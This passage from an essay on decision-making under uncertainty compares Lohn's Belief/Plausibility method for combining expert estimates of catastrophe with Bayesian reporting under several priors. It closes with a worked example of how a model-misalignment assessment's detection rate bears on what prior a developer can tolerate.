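Lohn's method has a problem similar to that of choosing a prior. Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each statement as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the analyst treats the rest as certainty that nothing will happen, one standard rule for combining the statements gives 4.2% for both quantities, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. An analyst who wanted a particular answer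 could choose among these options as easily as among priors. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had more practice with probabilities.

A Bayesian can also answer Lohn using his own die example. The 1/3 probability of a star assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gives each hidden side an even chance of a star gets 5/12. A Bayesian can show this ignorance about the hidden sides by reporting the answer under several priors, which many experts would find easier than dividing their opinion into three parts. Lohn's approach is closer to the Bayesian one than his paper's title suggests, since he wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome.

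A developer could largely meet both demands without claiming to know the prior. Suppose it can accept at most a 1% chance of misalignment. If its assessment would catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result is good enough for anyone whose prior is at most 9%. If the assessment would catch only half, the prior must be at most 2%. A reader who starts at 5% would accept the model in the first case and reject it in the second, and would know to ask for evidence about the detection rate.
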